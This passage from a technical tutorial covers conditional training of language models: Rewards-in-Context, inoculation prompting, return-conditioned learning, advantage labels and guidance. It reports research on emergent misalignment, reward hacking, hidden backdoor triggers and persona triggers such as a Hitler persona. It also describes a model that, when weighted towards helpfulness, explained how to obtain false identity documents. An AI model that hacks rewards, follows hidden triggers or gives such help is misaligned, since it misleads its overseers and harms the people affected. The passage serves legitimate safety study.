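| Full instructions | 0.3 | 4 | 1 |
| One-line tip | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
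| Short summary | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Rambling story | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

No training example matches a request for 4 on both scores. Bayes' rule therefore gives no prediction, as with a critique that no critic wrote, and the network has to extrapolate.

One network might treat the scores as approximate and favour answers that score close to the request. If each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between its scores and the requested (4, 4), the short summary gets 68 per cent of the probability, the one-line tip 18 per cent and the full instructions 14 per cent. The average answer would then score 2.8 for helpfulness and 2.2 for brevity. Another network might ignore brevity and write the full instructions. A third might have learned separately how to be complete and how to be brief, and combine the two in a compact list of steps unlike anything in the data. All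 three could fit the training data equally well, so a developer can tell which one they have only by sampling and scoring its answers.

### Rewards-in-Context

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC) for such trade-offs. RiC scores each answer with several reward models, rescales each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and writes the results after the prompt to one decimal place. For example, a label might contain a harmlessness score of 1.3 and a helpfulness score of −0.4. Decimal numbers let a user ask for a score higher than any in the data, which a fixed set of reward tokens does not allow.

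Few texts in the HH data score high on both rewards, so after the first round of fine-tuning, RiC prompts the model to generate more. Each prompt requests the maximum score on every reward except one, and a random score on the remaining one. The reward models score the answers, and RiC discards those that fall below the 70th percentile on every reward. The model then trains on the rest, labelled with the scores they received.

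The aim is to move towards the Pareto front, the set of results where no score can rise without another falling. In the tyre example, if the model wrote even one compact list of steps, the next round would have its first example of an answer that is both complete and brief. Without one, further rounds could only improve the compromise between completeness and brevity.

#### From weights to target scores

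Users can more easily say that harmlessness matters more to them than choose a score such as 2.3, so RiC converts their weights into scores. With N rewards, the target for reward i is

- the maximum, if the weight wᵢ is at least 1/N
- minimum + N × wᵢ × (maximum − minimum), if it is smaller

Yang and colleagues set the limits at about −4 and +4. They compared this rule with a simple linear one, minimum + wᵢ × (maximum − minimum), and with a curved rule that divides each weight by the square root of the sum of squared weights before applying the same formula. For two rewards, the targets are:

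| Weights | RiC's rule | Curved rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.0 and 4.0 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 4.0 and 0.8 | 3.4 and −0.8 | 1.6 and −1.6 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 4.0 and −2.4 | 4.0 and −3.1 | 3.2 and −3.2 |

The linear rule did worst, as expected, because it sets only average targets for a user who cares equally about both rewards. The other two rules gave similar results, although at equal weights one sets targets of 4.0 and the other only 1.7, so the model's answers evidently don't track the targets exactly. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 1 answer in 32,000 would reach 4 on one reward, and if the two rewards were also independent, about one in a billion would reach it on both. The HH dataset has 160,000 prompts, so RiC's target of 4.0 at equal weights nearly always requires extrapolation.

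#### Results and cost

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and compared RiC with two methods that use PPO. Multi-objective RLHF maximises a weighted sum of the rewards and trains a new model for every set of weights. Rewarded Soups trains one model per reward and averages their parameters according to the user's weights.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, five sets of weights | 1,477 |
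| Rewarded Soups, two rewards | 623 |
| RiC, first round only | 54 |
| RiC, with two further rounds | 153 |

RiC reached better combinations of scores than both methods on dialogue and summaries, using about a tenth of the compute of multi-objective RLHF. That saving depends on how many sets of weights the developer needs. For a single set, multi-objective RLHF would take about 295 GPU hours, and RiC would take roughly half that.

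The summary results may partly reflect different starting points. RiC began from the base model, which was already faithful to the original posts, while the PPO methods began from a fine-tuned model that had lost some of this faithfulness. The same reward models labeled the training data and scored the test outputs, so the results don't show whether people would prefer RiC's answers.

In one printed example, a user asked how to get a bank job with a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model explained which false documents to obtain. With equal weights it gave ordinary advice about applying for jobs, and with all the weight on harmlessness it replied that it didn't understand. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful scores. Dong and colleagues suggest letting users set only some of the attributes unless they have an acceptable reason to change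 the others.

RiC also failed when two rewards had a positive correlation of 0.60 or 0.35. The model mostly followed one score and ignored the other, and changing the weights produced no clear set of trade-offs. Attribute strings may have the same problem, since their helpfulness and correctness scores are even more closely correlated.

### Weights, targets and later work

Recent work still uses scores and weights in prompts. As a baseline for their own steering method, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations with SteerLM-style lists of attributes and levels. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the reward for an answer is the sum of its harmlessness and helpfulness scores, weighted as the prompt specifies.

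A prompt can give each quality a weight instead of a score. Weights such as "50% helpful, 50% brief" specify how to choose among possible answers, so there is always a best available answer. Scores such as "helpfulness 4, brevity 4" describe an answer that may not exist. However, weights don't guarantee any particular length, and the model can't learn to follow them from labelled text alone, because an existing answer has scores but no weights.

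*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) measures how well responses match a target with several attributes. Its method predicts the attributes of candidate responses and selects the one closest to the target, rather than asking a language model to choose. The selected responses matched the targets better than random choices did, however many attributes the target had. According to the paper, part of the improvement comes from keeping the language model's own preferences out of the final choice. A developer could use the same method to choose among several samples from a score-conditioned model, but would not get the brief, complete tyre instructions if none of the samples contained them.

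## Tagging bad behaviour so that the untagged model avoids it

A model that learns to write good text after one label also learns to write bad text after the other. In an online discussion of the pretraining experiment, Korbak said the models tended to produce toxic text after the bad token. They didn't always do so, because many harmless sentences also carried that token. A developer can try to prevent users from entering the bad token. Another approach, inoculation prompting, labels only the bad behaviour during training and then drops the label, so that the model behaves well by default.

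### Erasing the bad token

Lu and colleagues pointed out that a developer could erase the embeddings of Quark's low-reward tokens before releasing a model. They expected this to make toxic text rarer but not to prevent it entirely. Commenters on the pretraining experiment proposed doing the same to the bad token. Another suggestion was to block the embedding's direction in the model's internal activations.

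Erasure stops a user who can only type text from entering the token. But in the smallest GPT-2, the token's embedding is just 768 of the model's 124 million parameters, and it only selects which kind of text the network writes. What the network learned from the bad sentences is spread over the other weights, which erasure leaves unchanged. Someone with a copy of the model could therefore train a new embedding that has the same effect as the old one. Ordinary text can also trigger the bad mode, as the adversarial prompts did even when the model's input contained the good token.

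### Asking for the fault during training

Two groups independently tested inoculation prompting in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) worked mainly with GPT-4.1, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) used smaller open models. Both groups put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before the training examples, fine-tuned the model as usual, and left the instruction out afterwards.

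In Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment, the training data are answers to school mathematics questions, all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model both habits. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. A model trained with an instruction to use capitals answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

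The team repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B. The model inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalised English 75 per cent of the time when the test prompt was "Be concise" and 35 per cent of the time when it was "You are a helpful assistant". The model inoculated against capitals wrote normal Spanish 96 and 100 per cent of the time under the same two prompts. Filtering could not have achieved this, because every training example was in capitalised Spanish.

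### Why the instruction protects the default

Suppose the probability that a model's first word is Spanish is normally 0.001, but rises to 0.9 when the model is instructed to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the loss on that word in a Spanish example is 6.91 nats, and training changes the weights to make Spanish more likely. With the instruction, the loss is only 0.11 nats, so training changes the weights much less. The instruction doesn't make the capital letters any less surprising, so the model still learns them. Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt works by making the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere.

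Wichers and colleagues put the idea into a formula:

change in the trait without the instruction = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

The second level is the model's level before training, and k is the share of the training effect that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model scores 10 on some trait, the training data score 90, and k is 0.8. If the instruction raises the model's score to 70, a gap of 20 points remains for training to close. Of these, 0.8 × 20, or 16 points, carry over, so the model ends at 26 without the instruction. It would end at 10 if the instruction raised its score to 90, and at 66 if the instruction raised it only to 20.

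The same formula applies to the traits a developer wants to keep, so a good instruction should elicit only the unwanted ones. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training prevented nearly all the brevity afterwards and kept almost all the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

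#### How it differs from a bad token

A bad token is informative because other text has the good token. In the Spanish experiment, every example had the same instruction, so the instruction could not help distinguish one example from another. Bayes' rule also cannot be used to predict the model's behaviour on prompts without the instruction, because the fine-tuning data contained none. Inoculation must therefore work through what the model learned about the instruction's words before fine-tuning.

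Two experiments by Tan and colleagues support this. When they used a meaningless string as the inoculation prompt for harmful code, it had no protective effect, so a brand-new token would presumably fail too. They also taught a model that "Alice" speaks German and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then trained it on German answers after the prompt "You are Alice." As Bob, the model still spoke Spanish. Without the first stage, the same training made Bob speak German. (A similar test with capital letters worked less well.)

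The wording of the prompt also matters in less predictable ways. In another test, GPT-4.1 was trained on lists of numbers from a model prompted to love owls, which raised the rate at which it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10 to 25 per cent. Training with prompts about loving owls prevented this increase, and so did training with a prompt about hating owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not.

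An inoculation prompt also needs no scorer to sort good text from bad. If only some examples have the fault, the developer can add the instruction only to those. Tan and colleagues added it to the Spanish half of a half-Spanish, half-French dataset, and the model learned to answer in French. Adding the instruction to clean examples seems fairly harmless. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss on their main measures, though one model became worse at following instructions.

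### Tests on harmful code, flattery and toxicity

Inoculation has a more serious use against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues induced emergent misalignment with three datasets: insecure code, solutions that cheat on tests, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the effect in all three.

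The models still wrote insecure code, however, because the prompt described malice in general and only kept this fault from spreading to other behaviour. Prompts with the word "malicious" brought misaligned answers close to zero, while "You are evil" had much less effect.

Wichers and colleagues tried to remove the narrow fault itself in four settings:

| Fault in the training data | What the instruction asked for | Result without the instruction |
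|---|---|---|
| Programs that work only for the visible test | Code that passes only that test | Two of four prompts gave better results than the untrained model |
| High ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | Higher ratings for those reviews | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Always agreeing with the user's answer | Treating the user's answer as correct | Most prompts reduced agreement with wrong answers |
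| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | A mean or harassing reply | Four of five prompts reduced harassment |

The first result is notable because every program in the training data cheated. The model presumably still learned from them to write valid code and follow requests, much as AlphaCode could learn from failed programs.

Choosing a prompt takes some testing. In the mathematics setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly each candidate prompt elicits the fault before training. The correlation between this measure and the prompt's success was 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases, but the method failed for a base model that did not follow the instructions.

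Safety training can cause the same difficulty. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts asking for bad medical advice or general misalignment often failed to produce either, possibly because the original model refused. Asking the model to play a villain worked better. The study proposes adapters, small sets of added weights, as an alternative to prompts.

### Reward hacking at Anthropic

Reinforcement learning can produce emergent misalignment even when developers supply no bad examples. A model may find a way to pass the tests without solving the task, and training then rewards this behaviour, which is called reward hacking. A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined what else such models learn. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in that study,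 and that Anthropic had begun to use it in training Claude. The reduction was in the spread of misbehaviour, not in how often the model hacks.

According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

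In the successful version, the model saw the same prompt when it wrote its answers and when it trained on them. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried editing the prompts of finished episodes to permit hacking, then fine-tuning on those episodes. This is close to a hindsight prompt, and it did not prevent misalignment, especially on tests where the model acts as an agent.

A related method, recontextualisation, changes the prompt in the opposite direction. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on the answer as if the prompt had permitted it. Unlike in Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, the label is deliberately wrong. The method teaches the model to behave well even when the instructions permit misbehaviour.

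### Traits that return under other prompts

Inoculation reduces the trait by default, but some of it can remain. Tan and colleagues' models still gave misaligned answers very occasionally, and other system prompts could bring the behaviour back fairly easily. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment and found that even harmless prompts asking for honesty or truth-seeking could trigger misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a model trained on secure code.

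They also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. In the inoculation prompt, they told the model to adopt an unexpected character when playing a role. To test the model, they asked for its name in the answer format of the 90 examples.

| Model and test prompt | Answers naming Hitler |
|---|---|
| Not inoculated, no system prompt | 31% |
| Inoculated, no system prompt | At most 1% in seven of ten training runs |
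| Inoculated, with the inoculation prompt | Nearly 100% |

Inoculation failed completely in one of the ten runs. In the others, an innocuous prompt worded similarly to the inoculation prompt triggered the persona at rates that varied from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. Even a prompt telling the model not to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the persona, so the model seems to have linked the persona to the prompt's form as well as its meaning. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

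If an instruction already produced exactly the behaviour in the training data, the model would have nothing left to learn and the instruction should not become a trigger. Answers written by another model usually differ from what the trained model would write under the same instruction, so training on them still strengthens the trait when the prompt is present. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately false answers to trivia questions. After training on another model's answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 per cent of the time under the inoculation prompt. When it was trained on its own answers instead, the rate was 11.6 per cent, and similar or opposite prompts no longer had any observed effect. Qwen3-32B showed no substantial reduction in misaligned answers.

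Including reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4 per cent after training on another model's plain answers, and 3.1 per cent after training on a reasoning model's answers with their reasoning. Most of that drop may have another cause, since training on the reasoning model's answers without the reasoning gave a rate of 6.3 per cent. The reasoning may help by explaining that the user wants a false answer, which gives the model a harmless reason for the behaviour.

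These results may help explain why inoculation worked well at Anthropic, where the model trained on its own answers and reasoning. They don't show that inoculation left no triggers there, because Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. In a small experiment by Bejjani, which they cite, the prompts that best protected the model's default behaviour were also the strongest triggers when they appeared at test time.

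Diluting bad training data with harmless data can also leave a model with triggers, as inoculation can. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mix, the model looked almost fully aligned in the usual tests, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for a code-like format. A developer who tests only the default mode could miss the problem with either inoculation or dilution.

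Inoculation can also make a model more willing to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues saw this in two of the six models they tested, and suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful requests.

### Narrower triggers and unknown faults

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait by bringing back the contrast between good and bad examples. Only examples with the trait get the inoculation prompt. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, prompts with the opposite meaning and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. The model can then learn not to show the trait just because a prompt has similar wording. The developer again needs clean examples and a way to identify them, which plain inoculation does not require.

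Using a new token instead of words does not by itself confine the misbehaviour to the intended prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches a model a "quarantine" token and includes it in the inoculation prompts. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still triggered the misbehaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

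All these methods depend on knowing what to inoculate against. Wichers and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a developer can't write the prompt without knowing the trait, or compare candidate prompts without measuring it. A general description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained a secret trigger and 6,000 secure ones without it. A prompt that mentioned malicious behaviour after "an unusual token" protected the model without naming the trigger. But telling the model only that it was being fine-tuned to have an unusual behaviour was much less effective.

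Removing the trait altogether requires changing the weights. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a 2026 method based on gradient routing, which sends the training updates from flagged examples into a separate set of new parameters that the developer deletes before release. Unlike erasing a token's embedding, deleting these parameters removes what the model learned from the flagged examples, to the extent that the routing kept it out of the other weights.

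## When asking for a high reward does not produce one

Conditional training teaches a model which answers carried a given label in the training data. Asking the model for a high reward may not produce an answer that earns one, because some answers in the data earned their reward by luck and some rewards are too rare for the model to learn how to reach them.

### Coverage and near-determinism

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived a bound on how far the reward a model obtains can fall short of the reward requested. They assumed unlimited data and a perfect learner, so any shortfall comes from the method itself. The bound needs three conditions:

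1. Coverage: from every starting point, at least a share α of the data earns the requested total reward f. In symbols, P(g = f | s₁) ≥ α, where s₁ is the starting point (for a language model, the prompt) and g is the total reward.
2. Near-determinism: each action a in a situation s leads to one particular reward r(s, a) and one next situation T(s, a), except with probability at most ε. In symbols, P(r ≠ r(s, a) or s′ ≠ T(s, a) | s, a) ≤ ε.
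3. Consistency: the request falls by each reward received along the way, as in the Decision Transformer.

If a task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, then

average requested reward − average obtained reward ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

A single answer that gets one score counts as one step, so H = 1 and the third condition holds automatically. With ε = 0.01 and half of the data earning the requested reward, the shortfall is at most 0.04. If only 1 per cent of the data earns it, the bound rises to 1.02, which guarantees nothing. With ε = 0, the model obtains exactly the requested reward, as long as some of the data earns it.

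A classifier or fixed reward model always gives the same text the same score, so ε is zero even if the score is wrong. Weak code tests also make the same errors each time they run on the same code. Luck affects the reward when the same answer can earn different rewards.

### An answer that wins by luck

Suppose answer A always earns a reward of 0.6, while answer B earns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the two are equally common in the data.

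| Request | Probability of A | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.45 |
| Exactly 1 | 0% | 0.30 |
| At least 0.5 | 77% | 0.53 |
| Exactly 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 |

Only B can earn a reward of 1, so a model that has learned the data perfectly always answers B when the user asks for a reward of 1. Its mean reward is then 0.3, which is half of what A would earn and less than the model would get with no request. New samples don't correct this, because the model keeps choosing B and, although the failures get other labels, every answer labelled 1 is still a B.

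Asking for 0.6 solves the problem here, but the developer would have to know that 0.6 is the highest reward an answer can reliably earn. In other cases, no request is good enough. In an example based on one by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a careful answer succeeds 90 per cent of the time but makes up only 10 per cent of the data, while a careless answer succeeds 10 per cent of the time and makes up the rest. Each accounts for half of the successes, so a model asked for success gives the careful answer half of the time and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. That is better than the 18 per cent in the data but far below the 90 per cent it would achieve by always giving the careful answer. With pass-or-fail rewards, asking for a pass cannot lower the average reward, because the probability that an answer is labelled a pass equals its mean reward.

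Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that a model can fail to earn even a modest reward when asked for it. In their gambling task, one action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. The data contain both actions equally often, so a third of the cases with a reward of 1 come from the gamble. A model asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

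They also proved when a perfect learner can reliably achieve a goal. Knowing that an attempt reached the goal must not help predict how the environment responded to each action. The gamble fails this test because knowing that the gambler earned 1 reveals how the dice fell. Their remedy, ESPER, first sorts past attempts into groups so that an attempt's group doesn't help predict the environment's responses. It then labels each attempt with its group's average reward instead of its own. In the gambling task, a group could contain all attempts that chose the same action.

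On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer won 57 per cent of games at its best setting and ESPER won 81 per cent. Training the Decision Transformer on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5 per cent of them did not help, as one would expect if the fault lies in the label. But ESPER has to learn a model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that the grouping may fail where such a model is hard to learn.

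### Noisy ratings and unpredictable users

An answer can get a high reward by luck, most simply when the reward is a single human rating. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a rater adds an independent error of the same size. Answers rated 2 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1 point above it in true quality. If three raters score each answer and their ratings are averaged, answers rated 2 points above the mean are about 1.5 points above it in true quality.

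This kind of noise weakens the effect of asking for a high reward but doesn't reverse it. The effect can reverse only when some answers divide raters more than others. If a plain explanation always gets 4 stars, and a joke gets 5 stars from 30 per cent of raters and 1 star from everyone else, asking for 5 stars produces the joke, whose average is 2.2. A model that predicts ratings from the text, such as SteerLM's attribute predictor, reduces this problem because one text's lucky rating has little influence on its prediction.

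Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks where outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a user asks a vague question, and the developer labels the whole conversation by how satisfied the user was at the end. The assistant can ask what the user meant, which always earns a fairly good rating, or it can guess. A correct guess saves time and earns the top rating, while a wrong guess earns the lowest. With the rewards from the luck example, a model conditioned on the top rating always guesses. The label also fails the test for a reliable goal, because knowing that a conversation got the top rating makes it more likely that the user's next message was "Yes, exactly".

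Here the developer needs the average outcome of the assistant's reply over the different ways a user might respond. Averaging over raters doesn't provide this, because they would all be judging the same lucky conversation. The developer could estimate the average outcome by continuing the conversation several times with simulated users, or by training a second model to predict it.

### Rare successes in long tasks

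Data from a deterministic task can still have poor coverage. If a task has ten steps and each is done correctly in half of the attempts, independently, only about 1 attempt in 1,000 gets all ten right. A method that evaluates each step separately can learn each correct choice from the half of the attempts that include it, but a method that labels whole attempts needs one of the rare attempts with every step correct. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

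They also tested this with a point that moves around a plane towards a goal in the centre. The training data came from a random walk. When a ring with a reward of −1 surrounded the goal, walks that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any had a positive total reward. Models conditioned on reward never learned to get a positive total. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, although a method that learns the value of individual actions did better. On standard robot benchmarks, methods that learn action values did better on most datasets, but conditioning did well on a small set of good human demonstrations.

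The same difficulty should affect a long mathematical proof that gets one label at the end. A failed proof may have nine good steps, and the "incorrect" label applies to those steps too.

### One threshold for easy and hard prompts

Coverage can also differ between prompts. Suppose a developer labels the better half of all samples "good", and 90 per cent of the samples for an easy prompt get that label but only 10 per cent of those for a hard prompt do. Asking for "good" then shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of 0.11 nats on the easy prompt and 2.30 nats on the hard one. The model also has only ten good examples to learn from in every hundred samples for the hard prompt.

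The label divides the samples evenly overall, but much of its information is about the prompt. Its entropy is 0.69 nats across both prompts, but once the model has read the prompt, only 0.33 nats remain to be explained by the answer. The training signal connecting the label with the answer's quality is therefore about half as strong as it would be if each prompt's samples were evenly split.

A rare label also magnifies the model's errors. A second bound from Brandfonbrener and colleagues covers a model that has not learned the labelled data exactly. The possible loss of reward is proportional to 1/α. For a single answer it is √(2L)/α, where L is the average KL divergence between the exact conditioned distribution and the learned one. If L is 0.005 nats, the possible loss is 0.11 with α = 0.9 and 1.0 with α = 0.1. In a mixture of prompts, the smallest α determines the bound.

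### Labelling by advantage

The remedy is to compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt, and the label records whether the advantage is positive. GRPO already makes this comparison in reinforcement learning. It also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards (*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2026).

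If the developer sets the threshold at each prompt's median reward, half of the answers to every prompt are positive, and asking for "positive" moves each distribution by 0.69 nats. A threshold at the mean gives a similar result when rewards are spread evenly around it, but it doesn't change the labels when rewards are pass-or-fail. If one answer in ten passes, the mean is 0.1, so passes still have a positive advantage and failures a negative one.

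Relative labels don't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. An answer labelled positive on a hard prompt may still be poor, like the omelette reply that Chain of Hindsight would label "good", and one labelled negative on an easy prompt may be adequate. The prompt's average is also noisy if it comes from only a few samples. REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning method, scales its advantages over a whole batch of prompts for this reason, according to *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026).

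The only test of relative labels in language models was a partial one, in which Abadal Lloret and colleagues sorted Quark's summaries separately for each post. The fullest test comes from robotics.

#### Advantage labels on a robot

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a model that the company Physical Intelligence trained to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The model receives camera images and a written command, and controls two robot arms. Their method, RECAP, works as follows:

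1. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the images and the command how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large negative value.
3. The program estimates each action's advantage and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the input. The robot's model then learns to predict the actions from the labelled data.

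Suppose the value function predicts that 300 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50, so the advantage is +20. This gives every action its own label, which also helps with long tasks because a good movement in a failed attempt can still get a positive label. Human corrections always count as positive.

The team set a separate threshold for each task, and usually about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts were labelled positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the model already succeeded most of the time but worked slowly, only about 10 per cent of the data were positive, so the positive label went to the fastest movements.

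Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of successful espresso and mixed-laundry runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. On T-shirts and shorts, RECAP completed far more items per hour than PPO or advantage-weighted regression, which gives better actions more weight in the loss, when all three used the same data. In a stricter test that required the collar to face up, the success rate reached 97 per cent after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

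These are the company's own results, and the comparison used stored data, which puts PPO at a disadvantage because it normally learns from fresh samples. The experiments are still good evidence that advantage labels work on a large model. They don't measure the benefit of advantage over a simpler label, because no baseline labelled actions by the raw outcome of the attempt.

### Guidance

A developer can also strengthen a request after training. Guidance, a technique from image generation, raises the label's probability to a power w:

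p(answer | prompt, w) ∝ p(answer | prompt) × p(label | prompt, answer)ʷ

With w = 0 the label has no effect, w = 1 is ordinary conditioning, and a larger w gives more weight to answers that are more likely to carry the label. Suppose two answers are equally common and have label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Ordinary conditioning gives the first a share of 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent. With w = 3, the weights are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.4³ = 0.064, and the first answer's share rises to 89 per cent.

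This requires no separate classifier. By Bayes' rule, p(label | prompt, answer) is proportional to p(answer | prompt, label) / p(answer | prompt), so one model can compute both probabilities if it has also learned to answer without a label. RECAP omits the label from 30 per cent of its training examples for this purpose.

Guidance helps in the earlier example of careful and careless answers, where no choice of target was good enough. With w = 2, the careful answer has weight 0.1 × 0.9² and the careless answer has weight 0.9 × 0.1², so the careful answer's share rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

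In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) proved that guidance with any w ≥ 0 does at least as well as the original policy if the label's probability never falls as the advantage rises. Asking for a reward of exactly 1 in the luck example violates this condition because B has the lower mean but the higher label probability, so the label favours the wrong answer and guidance can't correct that.

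The proof also connects guidance with RLHF. If the label's probability is exponential in the reward, as in the random label from the first section, doubling w has the same effect as halving β. A developer can therefore choose the strength of the KL penalty after training instead of training a new model for each value. But with a fixed threshold, every label probability is 0 or 1, so in theory raising it to a power changes nothing. Frans and colleagues found that w still made a difference in practice, perhaps because a network learns only a smooth approximation of the threshold.

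Their clearest experiment used simulated robots with a goal as the label, and no value function. The table gives success rates in per cent for the same kind of model at three strengths:

| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a giant maze | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 15 | 42 | 53 |
| Moving one cube, from camera images | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 0 | 46 | 41 |

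Raising w from 1 to 3 increased the average on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on three, though many of the differences were within the spread between runs. Performance sometimes fell at large values of w. Amin and colleagues saw overly aggressive movements at high values, so they relied mainly on a stricter threshold and used w between 1.5 and 2.5 where it helped.

#### Guidance one token at a time

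A language model can apply guidance to each next token. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) does this by running the model with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference:

score(token) = log p(token | text so far) + w × [ log p(token | label, text so far) − log p(token | text so far) ]

In that work, the prompt replaces the label. The model makes two predictions per token, which roughly doubles the computation needed for generation.

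Guidance applied token by token gives a different result from guidance applied to whole answers. Suppose two opening words are equally likely. Every answer that starts with the first has a label probability of 0.6, while answers that start with the second are evenly split between 1.0 and 0.1. With w = 3, the formula for whole answers gives the second word 70 per cent of the probability. Guidance at the first token uses only the average label probabilities, 0.6 and 0.55, and gives the second word 44 per cent.

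Guidance can also favour very unlikely tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.0001 with the label and 0.000001 without it, the ratio is 100, and with w = 3 the token's weight becomes 0.000001 × 100³ = 1. A token with a probability of 0.5 either way keeps a weight of 0.5, so the unlikely token would be twice as likely to be chosen. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), which uses guidance to make models follow their system prompts, therefore excludes tokens that are improbable under the ordinary prompt, and reports that this works well.

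Both of these applications strengthen an instruction rather than a quality label. DExperts, a baseline in the Quark experiments, is closer to guidance on quality, since it combines a model of good text with a model of bad text. Guidance is still not widely used when language models generate text, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies it during reinforcement learning instead.

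## Conditional training against PPO, DPO and KTO

Conditional training on a bad answer makes that answer more probable after the "bad" label. The answer's probability after the "good" label falls only indirectly, as good answers become more probable there. It may also rise, because the model uses the same parameters for both labels. PPO and preference losses such as DPO and KTO instead lower the bad answer's probability under the prompt users will enter. The original experiments with Quark and Chain of Hindsight used PPO as a baseline, but not DPO or KTO.

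### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the optimum of RLHF, where an answer's probability is proportional to p₀(answer) × exp(reward/β) and p₀ is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log [ p(answer) / p₀(answer) ] + a constant for the prompt

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley-Terry model of human choice. In that model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The constant cancels in the difference, so a developer can train the language model on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model:

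DPO loss = − log σ( β log [ pθ(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ] − β log [ pθ(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ] )

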